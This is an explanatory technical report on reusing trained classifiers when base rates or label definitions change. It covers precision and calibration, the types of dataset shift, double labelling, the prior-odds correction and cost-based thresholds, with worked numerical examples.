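# Reusing a trained model when base rates and label definitions have changed

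## What a model's score depends on

A predictive model, or classifier, takes a description of a case, such as a patient or a loan, and returns a score that represents how likely the case is to belong to a class of interest, such as patients who develop sepsis or loans that default. Developers build the model from past cases with known outcomes. Textbook methods assume that future cases will arise under the same conditions, but conditions often change. Storkey (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a consultancy that sells software for detecting network intrusions, built from data four years old. The consultancy needs to know whether the software still works and, if not, whether a simple adjustment would be enough or the whole analysis has to be redone.

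Questions about reusing a model are hard to answer when the outcome has become rarer or more common, or when the people who record it have begun to define it differently. Telling these changes apart requires a few terms and one identity from probability theory.

### Regimes, labels and measures of performance

A regime is the set of conditions under which cases arise and people label and act on them. The source regime supplied the training data, and the target regime is the place or period in which someone intends to use the model. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) uses "source domain" and "target domain" for the populations that supply the training and test observations. "Regime" is slightly broader because it also includes how people record the outcome and what they do about it.

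The label of a case, written y, is the answer the model should give, either positive (1) or negative (0). The input, written x, is everything the model receives about the case. A label rule is the definition and recording procedure that determine whether a case is labeled positive or negative. For diabetes, one label rule might require a blood-sugar reading above a stated limit, and another might require a billing code in the hospital's records. The base rate, also called prevalence or prior, is the share of cases in a regime that are labeled positive, so it depends on both the label rule and the population.

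Most systems act only on scores above a threshold, for instance by alerting a nurse or hiding a post. A case that scores above the threshold is flagged. Sensitivity is the share of positives that the system flags, and specificity is the share of negatives that it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also causes more false alarms, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive.

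Two other measures need no threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, one in five of the cases it scores at 0.2 is positive.

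### One test at several base rates

Take an invented test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and apply it to 10,000 people.

| Base rate | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 500 of 5,000 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 9,000 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 8.3% |

The test is the same in every row. It catches nine positives in ten and clears nine negatives in ten. But at a base rate of 1% there are 99 negatives for each positive, and a tenth of a very large group outnumbers nine tenths of a small one. In general,

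precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

The arithmetic is easier in odds. A flag from this test multiplies the odds of being positive by 0.9/0.1, which is 9. Starting odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Starting odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%.

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this, because the test labels 90% of people correctly at all three base rates. At a base rate of 1%, a test that flagged nobody would be right 99% of the time. The middle row also resembles a more realistic case. Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, describes a spam filter trained on mail that was half spam, when only 10% of real-world mail is spam. If that filter had the same error rates as the invented test, half of the messages in its spam folder would be legitimate.

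*Available Guardrails* (2026) reports the same effect in a system that may decline to answer. Requests outside the system's scope made up 6.25% of the traffic in the evaluation pool. When they made up 30%, the precision of the unchanged policy fell to 75.3%. With an exact correction for the new frequencies, precision was 93.5%.

Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC do not depend on the base rate, as long as the cases within each class look the same as before. Sensitivity is computed only on positives and specificity only on negatives, while AUROC compares one positive with one negative at a time. Precision and calibration do depend on the base rate, because precision is measured among flagged cases and calibration among cases with the same score, and both groups mix positives and negatives. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) accordingly defines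 calibration relative to a particular sample, and points out that a classifier cannot in general be well calibrated on two samples whose base rates differ but whose cases within each class look the same. A model can therefore have a good AUROC in the target regime and still produce badly wrong probabilities.

### Two ways to write the joint distribution

The joint distribution p(x,y) gives the probability that a case drawn at random has input x and label y. There are two equivalent ways to split it:

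p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y).

The first version draws an input and then a label for it. Here p(x) describes which cases arrive, and p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input, which is what the model's score tries to estimate. The second version draws a label and then a case that carries it. Here p(y) is the base rate, and p(x|y) describes what positives look like and what negatives look like. Setting the two versions equal and dividing by p(x) gives Bayes' rule:

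p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y) / p(x).

So a correct score depends on the base rate, even though the base rate is not one of the inputs. A model learns the base rate from its training data, and its score still reflects the source regime's base rate after the model is moved to a new regime. The table above shows this rule applied to the input "flagged".

Both factorizations hold for any problem, but one usually has a factor that is more likely to stay the same, and the direction of cause and effect helps identify it. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) separate problems in which the inputs determine the class from problems in which the class determines the inputs. Medical diagnosis is their example of the second kind, because the disease produces the symptoms. In that case, p(x|y) may stay the same while the disease becomes more or less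 common.

The rule for assigning labels can determine which causal direction applies. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) propose asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. For a photograph of a mole labelled with a biopsy result, the answer is no, because the disease causes both the mole's appearance and the biopsy result. If the label is a doctor's visual judgement of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant", the answer is yes, even though the photograph can be the same.

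### Three kinds of change

Input shift, also called covariate shift, is a change in which cases arrive while the correct label for each stays the same. In symbols, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. Storkey gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes the population's habits, but a person with a given smoking history has the same risk as before, so a correct model needs no change. An imperfect model may still become less accurate. For example, a straight line fitted to curved data can predict well over the old range of inputs and badly over the new one.

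The ban would also lower the base rate, because fewer smokers would mean fewer cancers. A different base rate therefore doesn't prove that the next kind of shift has occurred, and González and colleagues warn against treating every change in p(y) as that kind of shift.

In a base-rate shift, the class frequencies p(y) change, but the distribution of cases within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical model trained in August to recognise pneumonia from chest X-rays, using a training set in which 0.1% of patients have it. In January, the same model predicts pneumonia for 5% of the week's patients. Infected lungs look the same as before, but more patients have them. The true share is probably above 5%, because a model trained at the August base rate will lean towards "healthy"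 when the image is unclear. A cough is also stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic than it was in summer.

In a label-rule change, the same case gets a different correct label because the label's definition or the way it is recorded has changed. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives as examples diagnostic criteria for mental illness and the names of soft drinks, which vary by region in the United States. Castro and colleagues call the medical version "annotation shift" and expect it where the centres in an international project follow slightly different annotation policies or grading scales.

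A change in the labeling rule is one form of concept shift. Concept shift also includes cases where the definition stays the same but the world changes, such as when a virus mutates and begins to cause different symptoms.

The following table adapts González and colleagues' scheme to these terms. Its entry for inputs under a label-rule change assumes that nothing else changes at the same time.

| | Which inputs arrive, p(x) | Base rate, p(y) | Look of each class, p(x given y) | Label odds for a given input, p(y given x) |
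|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift | changes | may change | normally changes | same |
| Base-rate shift | changes | changes | same | changes |
| Label-rule change | same | normally changes | changes | changes |

The last column often causes confusion because p(y|x) can change for two reasons. The label's definition may have changed, or the base rate may have shifted, which changes p(y|x) by Bayes' rule even if the definition stays the same. A base-rate shift leaves p(x|y) unchanged, while a new definition changes it. For example, more patients have pneumonia in January, but they are the same sort of people as before, whereas a new definition of pneumonia would pick out a different group.

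### Two meanings of "label shift"

The term "label shift" has more than one meaning, but in most research it means a base-rate shift. Lipton and colleagues use it that way, and so does *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026), which describes p(x|y) as stable while p(y) changes across domains.

Some teaching material uses "label shift" for nearly the opposite situation. Sontag's *Dataset Shift*, a set of slides for an MIT course on machine learning in healthcare, defines it as a change in p(y|x) that comes from labels "taking on a new meaning", which this report calls a label-rule change. The slides give the recorded onset of diabetes after 2009 as an example and note that automatically derived labels may change meaning.

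*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the standard equation for label shift but illustrates it with the arrival of a previously absent class, and classifies label shift under "semantic shifts". Base-rate shift also has several names, including "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "class-prior change". Moreno-Torres and colleagues complained in 2012 that such inconsistency made the literature hard to search.

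Because the term "label shift" is ambiguous, someone whose label definition has changed may use it to look up a remedy. They will find methods that assume p(x|y) has stayed fixed, but a new definition changes p(x|y). It is safest to ignore the name and check which distribution a method assumes is fixed.

### Why a new label rule usually brings a new base rate

Base rates and label definitions often change together because redefining a label changes how many cases fall into each class. González and colleagues took about 7.8 million Amazon book reviews, each rated from one to five stars, and divided them into two classes by choosing a cutoff. In their data, 58.2% of the reviews have five stars and 16.0% have four. The base rate for the same reviews is therefore 74.2% if four stars or more counts as positive, and 58.2% if only five stars does.

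The four-star reviews are the disagreement set, the cases that the old and new rules label differently. In general, the new base rate equals the old one, plus the share of cases that turn from negative to positive, minus the share that turn from positive to negative. It stays the same only if those two shares are equal. That can happen when a revised definition drops some cases and admits others, but a rule that has only become stricter or looser moves cases in one direction. Sontag and Szolovits, in *Robustness to Dataset Shift*, mention testing a model for type 2 diabetes against the label "diabetes", which may include type 1. Every patient whose label changes under the broader rule becomes a positive, so the base rate can only go up.

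The composition of both classes changes at the same time. Under the stricter rule for reviews, the negatives include a large number of four-star reviews, many of them presumably full of praise, so p(x|y) changes for both classes. Correcting for base rates alone therefore will not repair the scores. Moreno-Torres and colleagues left aside the case in which the class determines the inputs and both p(y) and p(x|y) change, partly because they thought it rarer than the other shifts and partly because they considered it "impossible to solve" at the time. Redefining a disease normally produces this combination of changes, so the case is unlikely to be rare in fields that revise their definitions.

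## Recording what changed between the two regimes

A new label rule usually changes the base rate too, so a rise in positives is not enough to identify what kind of change has happened. Further statistical analysis may not be enough either. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) lists three reasons why p(y|x) might change: the causal mechanism changed, the distribution of an unmeasured variable changed, or the selection of cases distorts the relationship. All three produce the same statistical pattern, but each needs a different remedy. The first task is therefore to write down how the two regimes differ, using policy documents, recording manuals and conversations with the people who do the recording.

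### A written comparison

Take an invented bank that wants to reuse a model for spotting suspicious payments. Its comparison might look like this.

| | Source regime | Target regime |
|---|---|---|
| Who is scored, and when | Personal accounts, at the moment of payment | Personal and business accounts, every night |
| Event that creates a positive label | Unexplained payment of more than 5,000 | Unexplained payment of more than 3,000 |
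| Who records it | The bank's own investigators | A contractor's staff |
| How long the outcome is observed | 90 days | 30 days |
| What follows a high score | A phone call to the customer | A block on the account |
| Cost of a false alarm | Ten minutes of staff time | A customer who cannot pay |

Adding business accounts is an input shift if the correct label for a given payment stays the same. A change in when or what data is recorded is harder to classify. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) covers changes in when patients interact with a hospital and which measurements the staff take. Suppose a hospital used to run a blood test only on patients who worried the doctors, and now runs it on everyone. The patients and their illnesses are the same, but having a test result is no longer a sign that a doctor was worried. The recorded inputs have a new distribution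 and a new relationship to the outcome, so the change looks like both an input shift and a concept shift.

The lower limit is the obvious label-rule change in the table. The new staff may be another, since two teams can read the word "unexplained" differently. Castro and colleagues warn that correcting for differences between annotators may require tedious calibration of the labels or partial re-annotation. For medical images, they would also want to know whether the scanner has changed and whether the disease shows up differently in the body.

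The observation period is also part of the label rule. If an investigator confirms a payment as suspicious on day 60, it is a positive under the 90-day period and a negative under the 30-day one. Even when the period stays fixed at 90 days, last week's payments have not had the full 90 days to be confirmed as suspicious, so counting them as negatives makes the base rate appear to fall when nothing has changed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which is about monitoring risk decision systems, points out that concept drift is also most likely to go undetected during this delay.

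How staff respond to a high score can change the outcome. If they call the customer, the bank learns whether there is an explanation, but if they block the payment, the customer may pay some other way and nobody asks for one. In medicine, a revised treatment protocol can similarly change how patients' features relate to their outcomes (*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*).

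The consequences of errors belong in the comparison because they help determine where the threshold should be, even though they affect neither the labels nor the probabilities. A threshold that made sense when a false alarm wasted ten minutes may be much too low when a false alarm locks someone out of an account.

### The disagreement set

When the label rule has changed, the next thing to establish is which cases fall into the disagreement set. Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, calls it the "affected set" and illustrates it with a rule whose amount threshold falls from 5,000 to 3,000:

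| Amount | Old rule: more than 5,000 | New rule: more than 3,000 | In the disagreement set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | negative | negative | no |
| 4,000 | negative | positive | yes |
| 6,000 | positive | positive | no |

Only payments above 3,000 and up to 5,000 change label. Every other label in the old archive is still correct.

Other clauses in a rule can make the set smaller. At the invented bank, a payment of 4,000 with a good explanation stays negative whatever the limit is, because the rule counts only payments that are both large and unexplained. Clauses joined by "or" have a similar effect. If a rule also counts every foreign payment as positive, a foreign payment of 4,000 is positive whatever the limit is.

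A revised definition can also make some negative labels positive and some positive labels negative. Lamaakal describes a policy that treats a payment as suspicious if it is over 5,000 or foreign. The revised policy instead flags payments that are over a lower limit and involve a device mismatch, as well as any payment to a blocked merchant. If the lower limit is 3,000, a domestic payment of 4,000 from an unfamiliar device becomes positive, while a domestic payment of 6,000 from the customer's usual phone to a merchant that isn't blocked becomes negative.

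The length of an edit is a poor guide to how many cases it affects. In Lamaakal's experiments, the standard threshold revision moved a limit from the 75th percentile of a variable to the 60th. If that were the rule's only clause, 15% of cases would change label and the base rate would rise from 25% to 40%. Across five kinds of revision, in data on payments, census records, network traffic and scientific papers, the disagreement set averaged 10.8% of the stored records. An unchanged model was 82.7% accurate under the new rules, compared with 92.8% for one retrained on a fully relabelled archive. The gap of about ten points is close to the size of the disagreement set, as expected, because with only two labels, a model that follows the old rule perfectly is wrong about every case in the set.

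If the set is small, overall accuracy will hide the problem. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift*, tested image classifiers after revisions such as splitting one category into two. An unchanged model was right about 94.2% of the images whose label had stayed the same, but only 51.6% of those whose label had changed. Suppose the second group made up 5% of all cases. Overall accuracy would then be

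0.05 × 51.6% + 0.95 × 94.2% = 92.1%,

which looks healthy for a model that fails on nearly half of the cases the revision was about.

### Why unlabelled cases cannot reveal a new rule

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues give a short proof that a rule change cannot be detected from the inputs alone when nothing else has changed. This is inconvenient because labels are expensive and new inputs are usually free.

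Suppose either the old rule or the new one is in force, with equal probability, and the inputs have the same distribution under both. An observer collects n unlabeled inputs and applies a test that returns "old" or "new". The test can be any procedure, including a randomized one.

Let q be the probability that the verdict is "new". This probability depends only on the test and on the distribution of the inputs. Since that distribution is the same under both rules, q is the same too.

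If the old rule is in force, the test errs when its verdict is "new", which happens with probability q. If the new rule is in force, it errs when its verdict is "old", which happens with probability 1 − q. The overall probability of error is therefore

½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½.

The test does exactly as well as tossing a coin, whatever the sample size n. If one rule is more likely beforehand, the best strategy is to choose it every time and ignore the data. The inputs don't have to be independent, as long as the whole sequence has the same distribution under both rules.

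A pure rule change also leaves the distribution of the model's scores unchanged, because the model computes them from the inputs. A dashboard that tracks the average score, the share of flagged cases or any other summary of the output will therefore look normal.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a numerical example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, follow the same normal distribution. The outcome is x₁²x₂ plus noise under the old rule and x₁x₂² plus noise under the new one. With 50,000 samples, a standard test for comparing distributions found no difference between the old and new inputs. It also found none between the old and new outcomes, because swapping the two inputs turns one formula into the other. Counting labels can therefore miss a change in the rule, so someone also has to check which cases carry which labels.

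Methods that estimate a model's accuracy without new labels also miss changes in the labelling rule. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that they commonly assume p(y|x) has stayed the same. One of them, importance weighting, takes labelled cases from the source regime and gives more weight to those whose inputs have become more common. If only the rule has changed, the inputs are as common as before, so all the weights are equal and the method returns the old accuracy.

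Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, reached a similar result for classifiers that return several plausible labels instead of one. They construct two target regimes with identical inputs, but in one regime a certain class also occurs in a region of inputs where it is absent in the other. Without target labels, a method cannot distinguish the two regimes. To be safe, it has to include that class in its predictions throughout the region, which adds an unnecessary label in the regime where the class never occurs there.

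Han and colleagues say that this holds only when nothing is known about how the two regimes are related. Methods that assume a pure input shift or a pure base-rate shift can work without labels because the assumption rules out most of the possibilities in advance. However, unlabelled data cannot rule out that the label rule changed as well.

The most useful way around the proof is to be told about the change. A published revision of the definition contains information that the inputs do not, which is a good reason to begin with documents. A rule change may also coincide with a change in the inputs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states that detectors without labels can find such combined changes, but these detectors test whether the inputs have changed, so an alarm doesn't show that the rule has changed too. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms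 with Real-world Data* (2020) suggests that a gradual change may sometimes be traceable through its intermediate stages, even if the first and last stages have the same inputs, but this is little help when a definition changes overnight.

### What unlabelled cases can show

A base-rate shift changes the mix of inputs. If more patients have pneumonia, more of the week's X-rays will show cloudy lungs. But a new scanner might also make lungs look cloudier, and the model's scores could rise in much the same way, so the two causes could be hard to tell apart.

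In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, a paper for the 2025 MICCAI conference on medical imaging, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues propose a way to tell these changes apart. Their method needs a labelled reference set from the source regime and an unlabelled test set from the target regime. It begins by comparing the two sets in two ways. The first uses the model's outputs, which respond strongly to a change in the base rate. The second uses general image features extracted by a separate neural network. That network was trained on unlabelled everyday photographs, so it picks up differences unrelated to the disease.

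If either comparison finds a significant difference, the method estimates the base rate in the test set and resamples the reference set to match it. It then repeats the comparisons:

- If the image features no longer differ, the verdict is a base-rate shift.
- If the features still differ, there is an input shift. The verdict is a mixture if the model's outputs differed before the resampling and no longer do.
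- If the features still differ and the outputs do not follow that pattern, the verdict is an input shift alone.

The team tested this on chest X-rays from Spain, mammograms from the United States and retinal photographs from three countries. They created the shifts by choosing which images went into the test set. For instance, they raised the share of X-rays with pneumonia from 4% to 20%, or cut the share of female patients from 51% to 25%. With 500 test images, the method correctly identified 91% of base-rate shifts and 87% of input shifts on average. It did less well when both kinds of shift occurred together, and was right 75% of the time when the proportion of women and the base rate both changed.

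Both comparisons were necessary. On the chest X-rays, with 1,000 test images, comparing image features detected every change in scanner or in the proportion of women but only 65% of base-rate shifts. Comparing the model's outputs detected 60% of shifts on average, and combining the two methods detected nearly all of them. In a longer version of the study, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) also ran the detectors on test sets with no shift and found false alarms in about 5% of runs for most datasets, the intended rate. Accuracy on mixtures averaged 85% with 1,000 images.

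These are good results for a method that needs no new labels. The distinction matters because, as Roschewitz and colleagues warn, applying a base-rate correction to an input shift may badly damage a model's calibration. But the method cannot identify a change in the label rule. If the definition of pneumonia changed and the patients did not, the method would normally report no shift. If pneumonia also became more common that winter, the method could report a base-rate shift, and the hospital might apply the standard correction to a model that still predicts pneumonia under the old definition. A result of "base-rate shift only" is therefore safe to act on only if the written comparison has already ruled out a new label rule.

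### Double labelling

When the comparison leaves any doubt about the label, the way to resolve it is to label the same cases under both rules. Sometimes a computer can do this. If the rule is an amount limit and the archive contains the amounts, running both versions over the archive gives the disagreement set exactly. Lamaakal reserves human labelling for revisions that depend on expert judgement, or on information that is missing, delayed or held elsewhere. In those cases a sample has to do:

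1. Draw cases from the target regime, including ones the system did not flag. A sample of flagged cases cannot reveal low-scoring cases that the new rule makes positive.
2. Divide the cases into bands by score and sample from every band.
3. Take extra cases near the boundary of the definition, where disagreements are most likely. For the falling limit these are payments between 3,000 and 5,000, with a margin on either side. For a definition in words, they are cases to which the reworded passage might apply.
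4. Ask reviewers to apply both rules to each case without seeing the model's score. Have a second reviewer repeat some of the cases under the same rule, because people disagree to some extent even when the rule is fixed, and that should not count as an effect of the revision.
5. When computing totals, weight each group by its real size.

The weighting matters a great deal. Suppose the invented bank has 100,000 payments in the target regime and double-labels 500 of them.

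| Group | Payments | Double-labelled | Disagreements | Estimated disagreements in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the boundary | 10,000 | 200 | 80 | 4,000 |
| Elsewhere, high score | 5,000 | 100 | 4 | 200 |
| Elsewhere, low score | 85,000 | 200 | 1 | 425 |

The raw disagreement rate is 85 in 500, or 17%. The weighted estimate is 4,625 in 100,000, or 4.6%. The raw figure is too high because the bank deliberately sampled more heavily where disagreements were likely. The estimate in the last row is also uncertain, since its one disagreement represents 425 payments. One disagreement in 200 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 2.75%, which would be over 2,300 payments. If that uncertainty matters, the bank should label more payments from the low-scoring group next.

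Reviewers should also record the direction of each disagreement, because the effect on the base rate depends on it.

The labels near the boundary are useful again if the bank later updates the model. Lamaakal compared ways of choosing cases for human labelling after a revision. With 32 labels, choosing uncertain cases from the part of the data that the revision might affect scored 89.2% on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity and averages over the classes, compared with 83.5% for choosing at random. Unlabelled cases also become somewhat useful again once labels exist. In simulations, *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) found that adding predictions for unlabelled cases made a test for concept shift considerably more powerful.

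### How many cases to label

Suppose reviewers double-label a simple random sample of 300 cases and find no disagreements. The true disagreement rate, d, might still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the probability of finding no disagreements is (1 − d)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when d = 1% and lower when d is higher. The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

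For other sample sizes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Sixty clean cases give a bound of about 5%, and about 3,000 give 0.1%. The formula requires a random sample from the target regime, so it does not apply directly to a sample with extra boundary cases.

Whether a 1% disagreement rate is small enough depends on the base rate. If 2% of payments are positive, it could mean that half of the positives have lost their label, or that the number of positives has grown by half. A random sample of 300 would contain only about six positives, which is too few to tell. A separate random sample of 300 cases that were positive under the old rule works better. If none of them changes, at most about 1% of the old positives have lost their label. New positives are harder to bound because they are scattered among a much larger number of negatives. Extra sampling near the boundary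 helps most with these.

Han and colleagues use the same arithmetic for each class separately. Their labelled audit can give a useful guarantee for a class only if

(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ/(2K),

where m is the number of labelled cases from that class, α is the share of its cases that the classifier may miss, δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, and K is the number of classes. With ten classes, a permitted miss rate of 10% and a risk of 5%, the audit needs at least 57 labelled cases from every class. For a class that makes up 1% of the target regime, a reviewer who labels cases at random would have to get through about 5,700 of them to find that many.

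## Correcting scores and thresholds when only the base rate has changed

If the written comparison and a double-labelled sample show that both regimes use the same label rule, and only the share of positives differs, the model does not need retraining. A short formula converts its old scores into scores for the new base rate, if that rate is known. Medical records or surveys may supply the rate. The next section covers ways to estimate it from unlabelled cases when they do not.

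### The prior-odds correction

Write b for the source base rate and L(x) for the likelihood ratio, p(x|positive) / p(x|negative), which is how many times more common the input x is among positives than among negatives. In odds form, Bayes' rule for the source regime is

odds of positive given x = L(x) × b/(1 − b).

In the target regime the base rate is b′. If the cases within each class look the same as before, L(x) has the same value, and the odds there are L(x) × b′/(1 − b′). Dividing the second expression by the first removes L(x):

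new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)].

The cancellation is useful because estimating L(x) directly for an input such as an X-ray would be very hard. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves the result for two classes. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a version for any number of classes. In this version, you multiply each class's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

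Take an invented model that learned from data in which half the cases were positive. A clinic wants to use it where 2% are. For a case with a score of 0.80:

1. The old odds are 0.80/0.20 = 4.
2. The source prior odds are 50/50 = 1, and the target prior odds are 2/98 = 0.0204.
3. The new odds are 4 × 0.0204 = 0.0816.
4. The new probability is 0.0816/1.0816, or about 7.5%.

Other scores change as follows.

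| Raw score, at a base rate of 50% | Corrected probability, at a base rate of 2% |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2% |
| 0.50 | 2.0% |
| 0.80 | 7.5% |
| 0.90 | 15.5% |
| 0.98 | 50.0% |
| 0.99 | 66.9% |

A raw score of 0.50 means the input provides no evidence either way, so the corrected probability is the new base rate. A case is as likely to be positive as negative only when its raw score reaches 0.98.

The correction never changes the order of the cases. If the clinic phones the twenty highest-scoring patients each day, it will phone the same twenty whether or not the scores are corrected. The correction matters when people read the scores as probabilities or compare them with a threshold.

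On the log-odds scale, multiplying the odds by a fixed ratio becomes adding a fixed number, here −3.89. For a logistic regression, this changes only the intercept. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, find the number to add from a labelled pilot sample in the target regime. They choose the value that makes the average corrected score equal the share of positives in the sample.

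The benefit of correcting scores depends on the size of the shift. Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on artificial data with two equally common classes, then tested them at base rates from 10% to 90%. At 10%, correcting with the true base rate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. At 40%, it raised accuracy only from 90.4% to 90.6%. Calling every case negative at the 10% base rate would have been right 90% of the time, so the uncorrected networks did almost no better than that.

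### What the correction assumes

The derivation assumes that p(x|y) is the same in both regimes. Saerens and colleagues illustrate this with a case-control study, in which researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease. The correction works if the researchers choose people only by whether they have the disease. If they prefer cases with obvious symptoms, the positives in the training data will differ from those in a clinic, and L(x) will be wrong for the clinic. A new label definition also breaks this assumption.

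The source scores also have to be calibrated. Suppose the invented model is overconfident, and only 70% of the cases it scores at 0.80 were positive in the source regime. At a base rate of 2%, the formula then gives 7.5%, but the correct probability is about 4.5%. The odds were too high by a factor of 1.7 before the correction, and they still are afterward. Checking calibration on held-out source data should therefore come first. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 even when they rank cases correctly.

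In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) found that poor calibration can matter much more than a shift in base rates. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for whatever options a user supplies. On a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, Jev was at least 90% confident about 45.5% of the examples, but only 67.4% of those predictions were correct. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 27.9 points even without a shift. Under simulated shifts, a base-rate correction reduced the gap by 1.8 points, while recalibrating on labelled data reduced it far more.

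Another easy mistake is to use the wrong source base rate, b, in the formula. It must be the base rate that the scores reflect, which may differ from the rate in the population the data came from. If 5% of a hospital's patients had a disease and the developers balanced the training set to 50%, then b is 50%. If they later recalibrated the model on a representative sample of patients, b is 5%.

A model like Jev has no training base rate for the task. Iqbal and colleagues instead use its average prediction on a development set, which would equal the true base rate if the model were calibrated. The average was close to the true class frequencies on a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, but far off for the hateful posts, where the model was biased towards some labels.

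### Setting the threshold from costs

A corrected probability still needs a threshold. Suppose a miss costs as much as nine false alarms, and correct decisions cost nothing. For a case with probability p of being positive, leaving it alone costs 9p on average and flagging it costs 1 − p. Flagging is cheaper when 9p > 1 − p, that is, when p is above 10%. In general, the threshold is

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

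The base rate doesn't appear in this formula and affects the decision only through p, so the clinic can keep its 10% threshold as long as it applies it to corrected scores. Alternatively, it can leave the scores alone and raise the threshold. A probability of 10% is odds of 0.111, and 0.111/0.0204 = 5.44, which corresponds to a raw score of about 0.845. The two methods flag the same patients. Doing both would be a mistake, because the clinic would then flag only patients with raw scores above 0.996.

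Doing neither can be just as harmful. The clinic had decided to accept at most nine false alarms to find one positive patient, so the right threshold in the source regime was a raw score of 0.10. In the target regime, a patient with that score has a 0.23% chance of being positive, so the clinic would be accepting 441 false alarms to find one positive patient at that score.

The costs may differ from case to case. Elkan gives the example of credit card payments, where approving a fraudulent payment loses its full amount, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and refusing a payment gains $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it isn't. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above 3.8%, so it can be sensible to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate.

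Some teams build the costs or the new base rate into the model by adding or removing training cases of one class. Elkan derives the right proportions but argues that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and computing the decisions from the model's probabilities.

Raising the raw threshold from 0.10 to 0.845 lowers sensitivity, so the clinic misses a larger share of its positives. It accepts this because positives are now so rare, but the people who approve the change should know about it. Li and colleagues studied a system that either clears lung cancer patients or sends them to human review. After a base-rate correction, the system sent fewer patients to review, but some of the extra patients it cleared later had the event it was meant to predict.

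Li and colleagues based their thresholds on a statistical guarantee instead of costs. The system returned a set of possible outcomes that should include the true one for 90% of patients. Because only 22.8% of patients had the event, the guarantee would still hold if all the errors fell in that group and the set left out the event for 44% of them (10/22.8). They therefore measured directly how many patients with the event the system cleared. They also used separate groups of patients to fit the correction, set the threshold and evaluate the result.

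### Which measures move with the base rate

A hypothetical classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at a fixed raw threshold. A miss is again as bad as nine false alarms.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89.8% |
| Precision | 88.9% | 14.0% |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Expected cost per case | 0.95 | 0.134 |
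| Cost of the best fixed decision | 0.50 | 0.18 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it falls when precision does. Accuracy goes up, because most cases are now negative and the classifier does better on negatives. AUROC would be the same in both columns. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave AUROC unchanged.

Expected cost is the average cost of the classifier's errors:

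cost of a miss × base rate × (1 − sensitivity) + cost of a false alarm × (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity).

Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, points out that this formula can combine the sensitivity and specificity from an existing test set with whatever base rate the user expects in practice. The user doesn't have to discard or duplicate test cases to match that rate.

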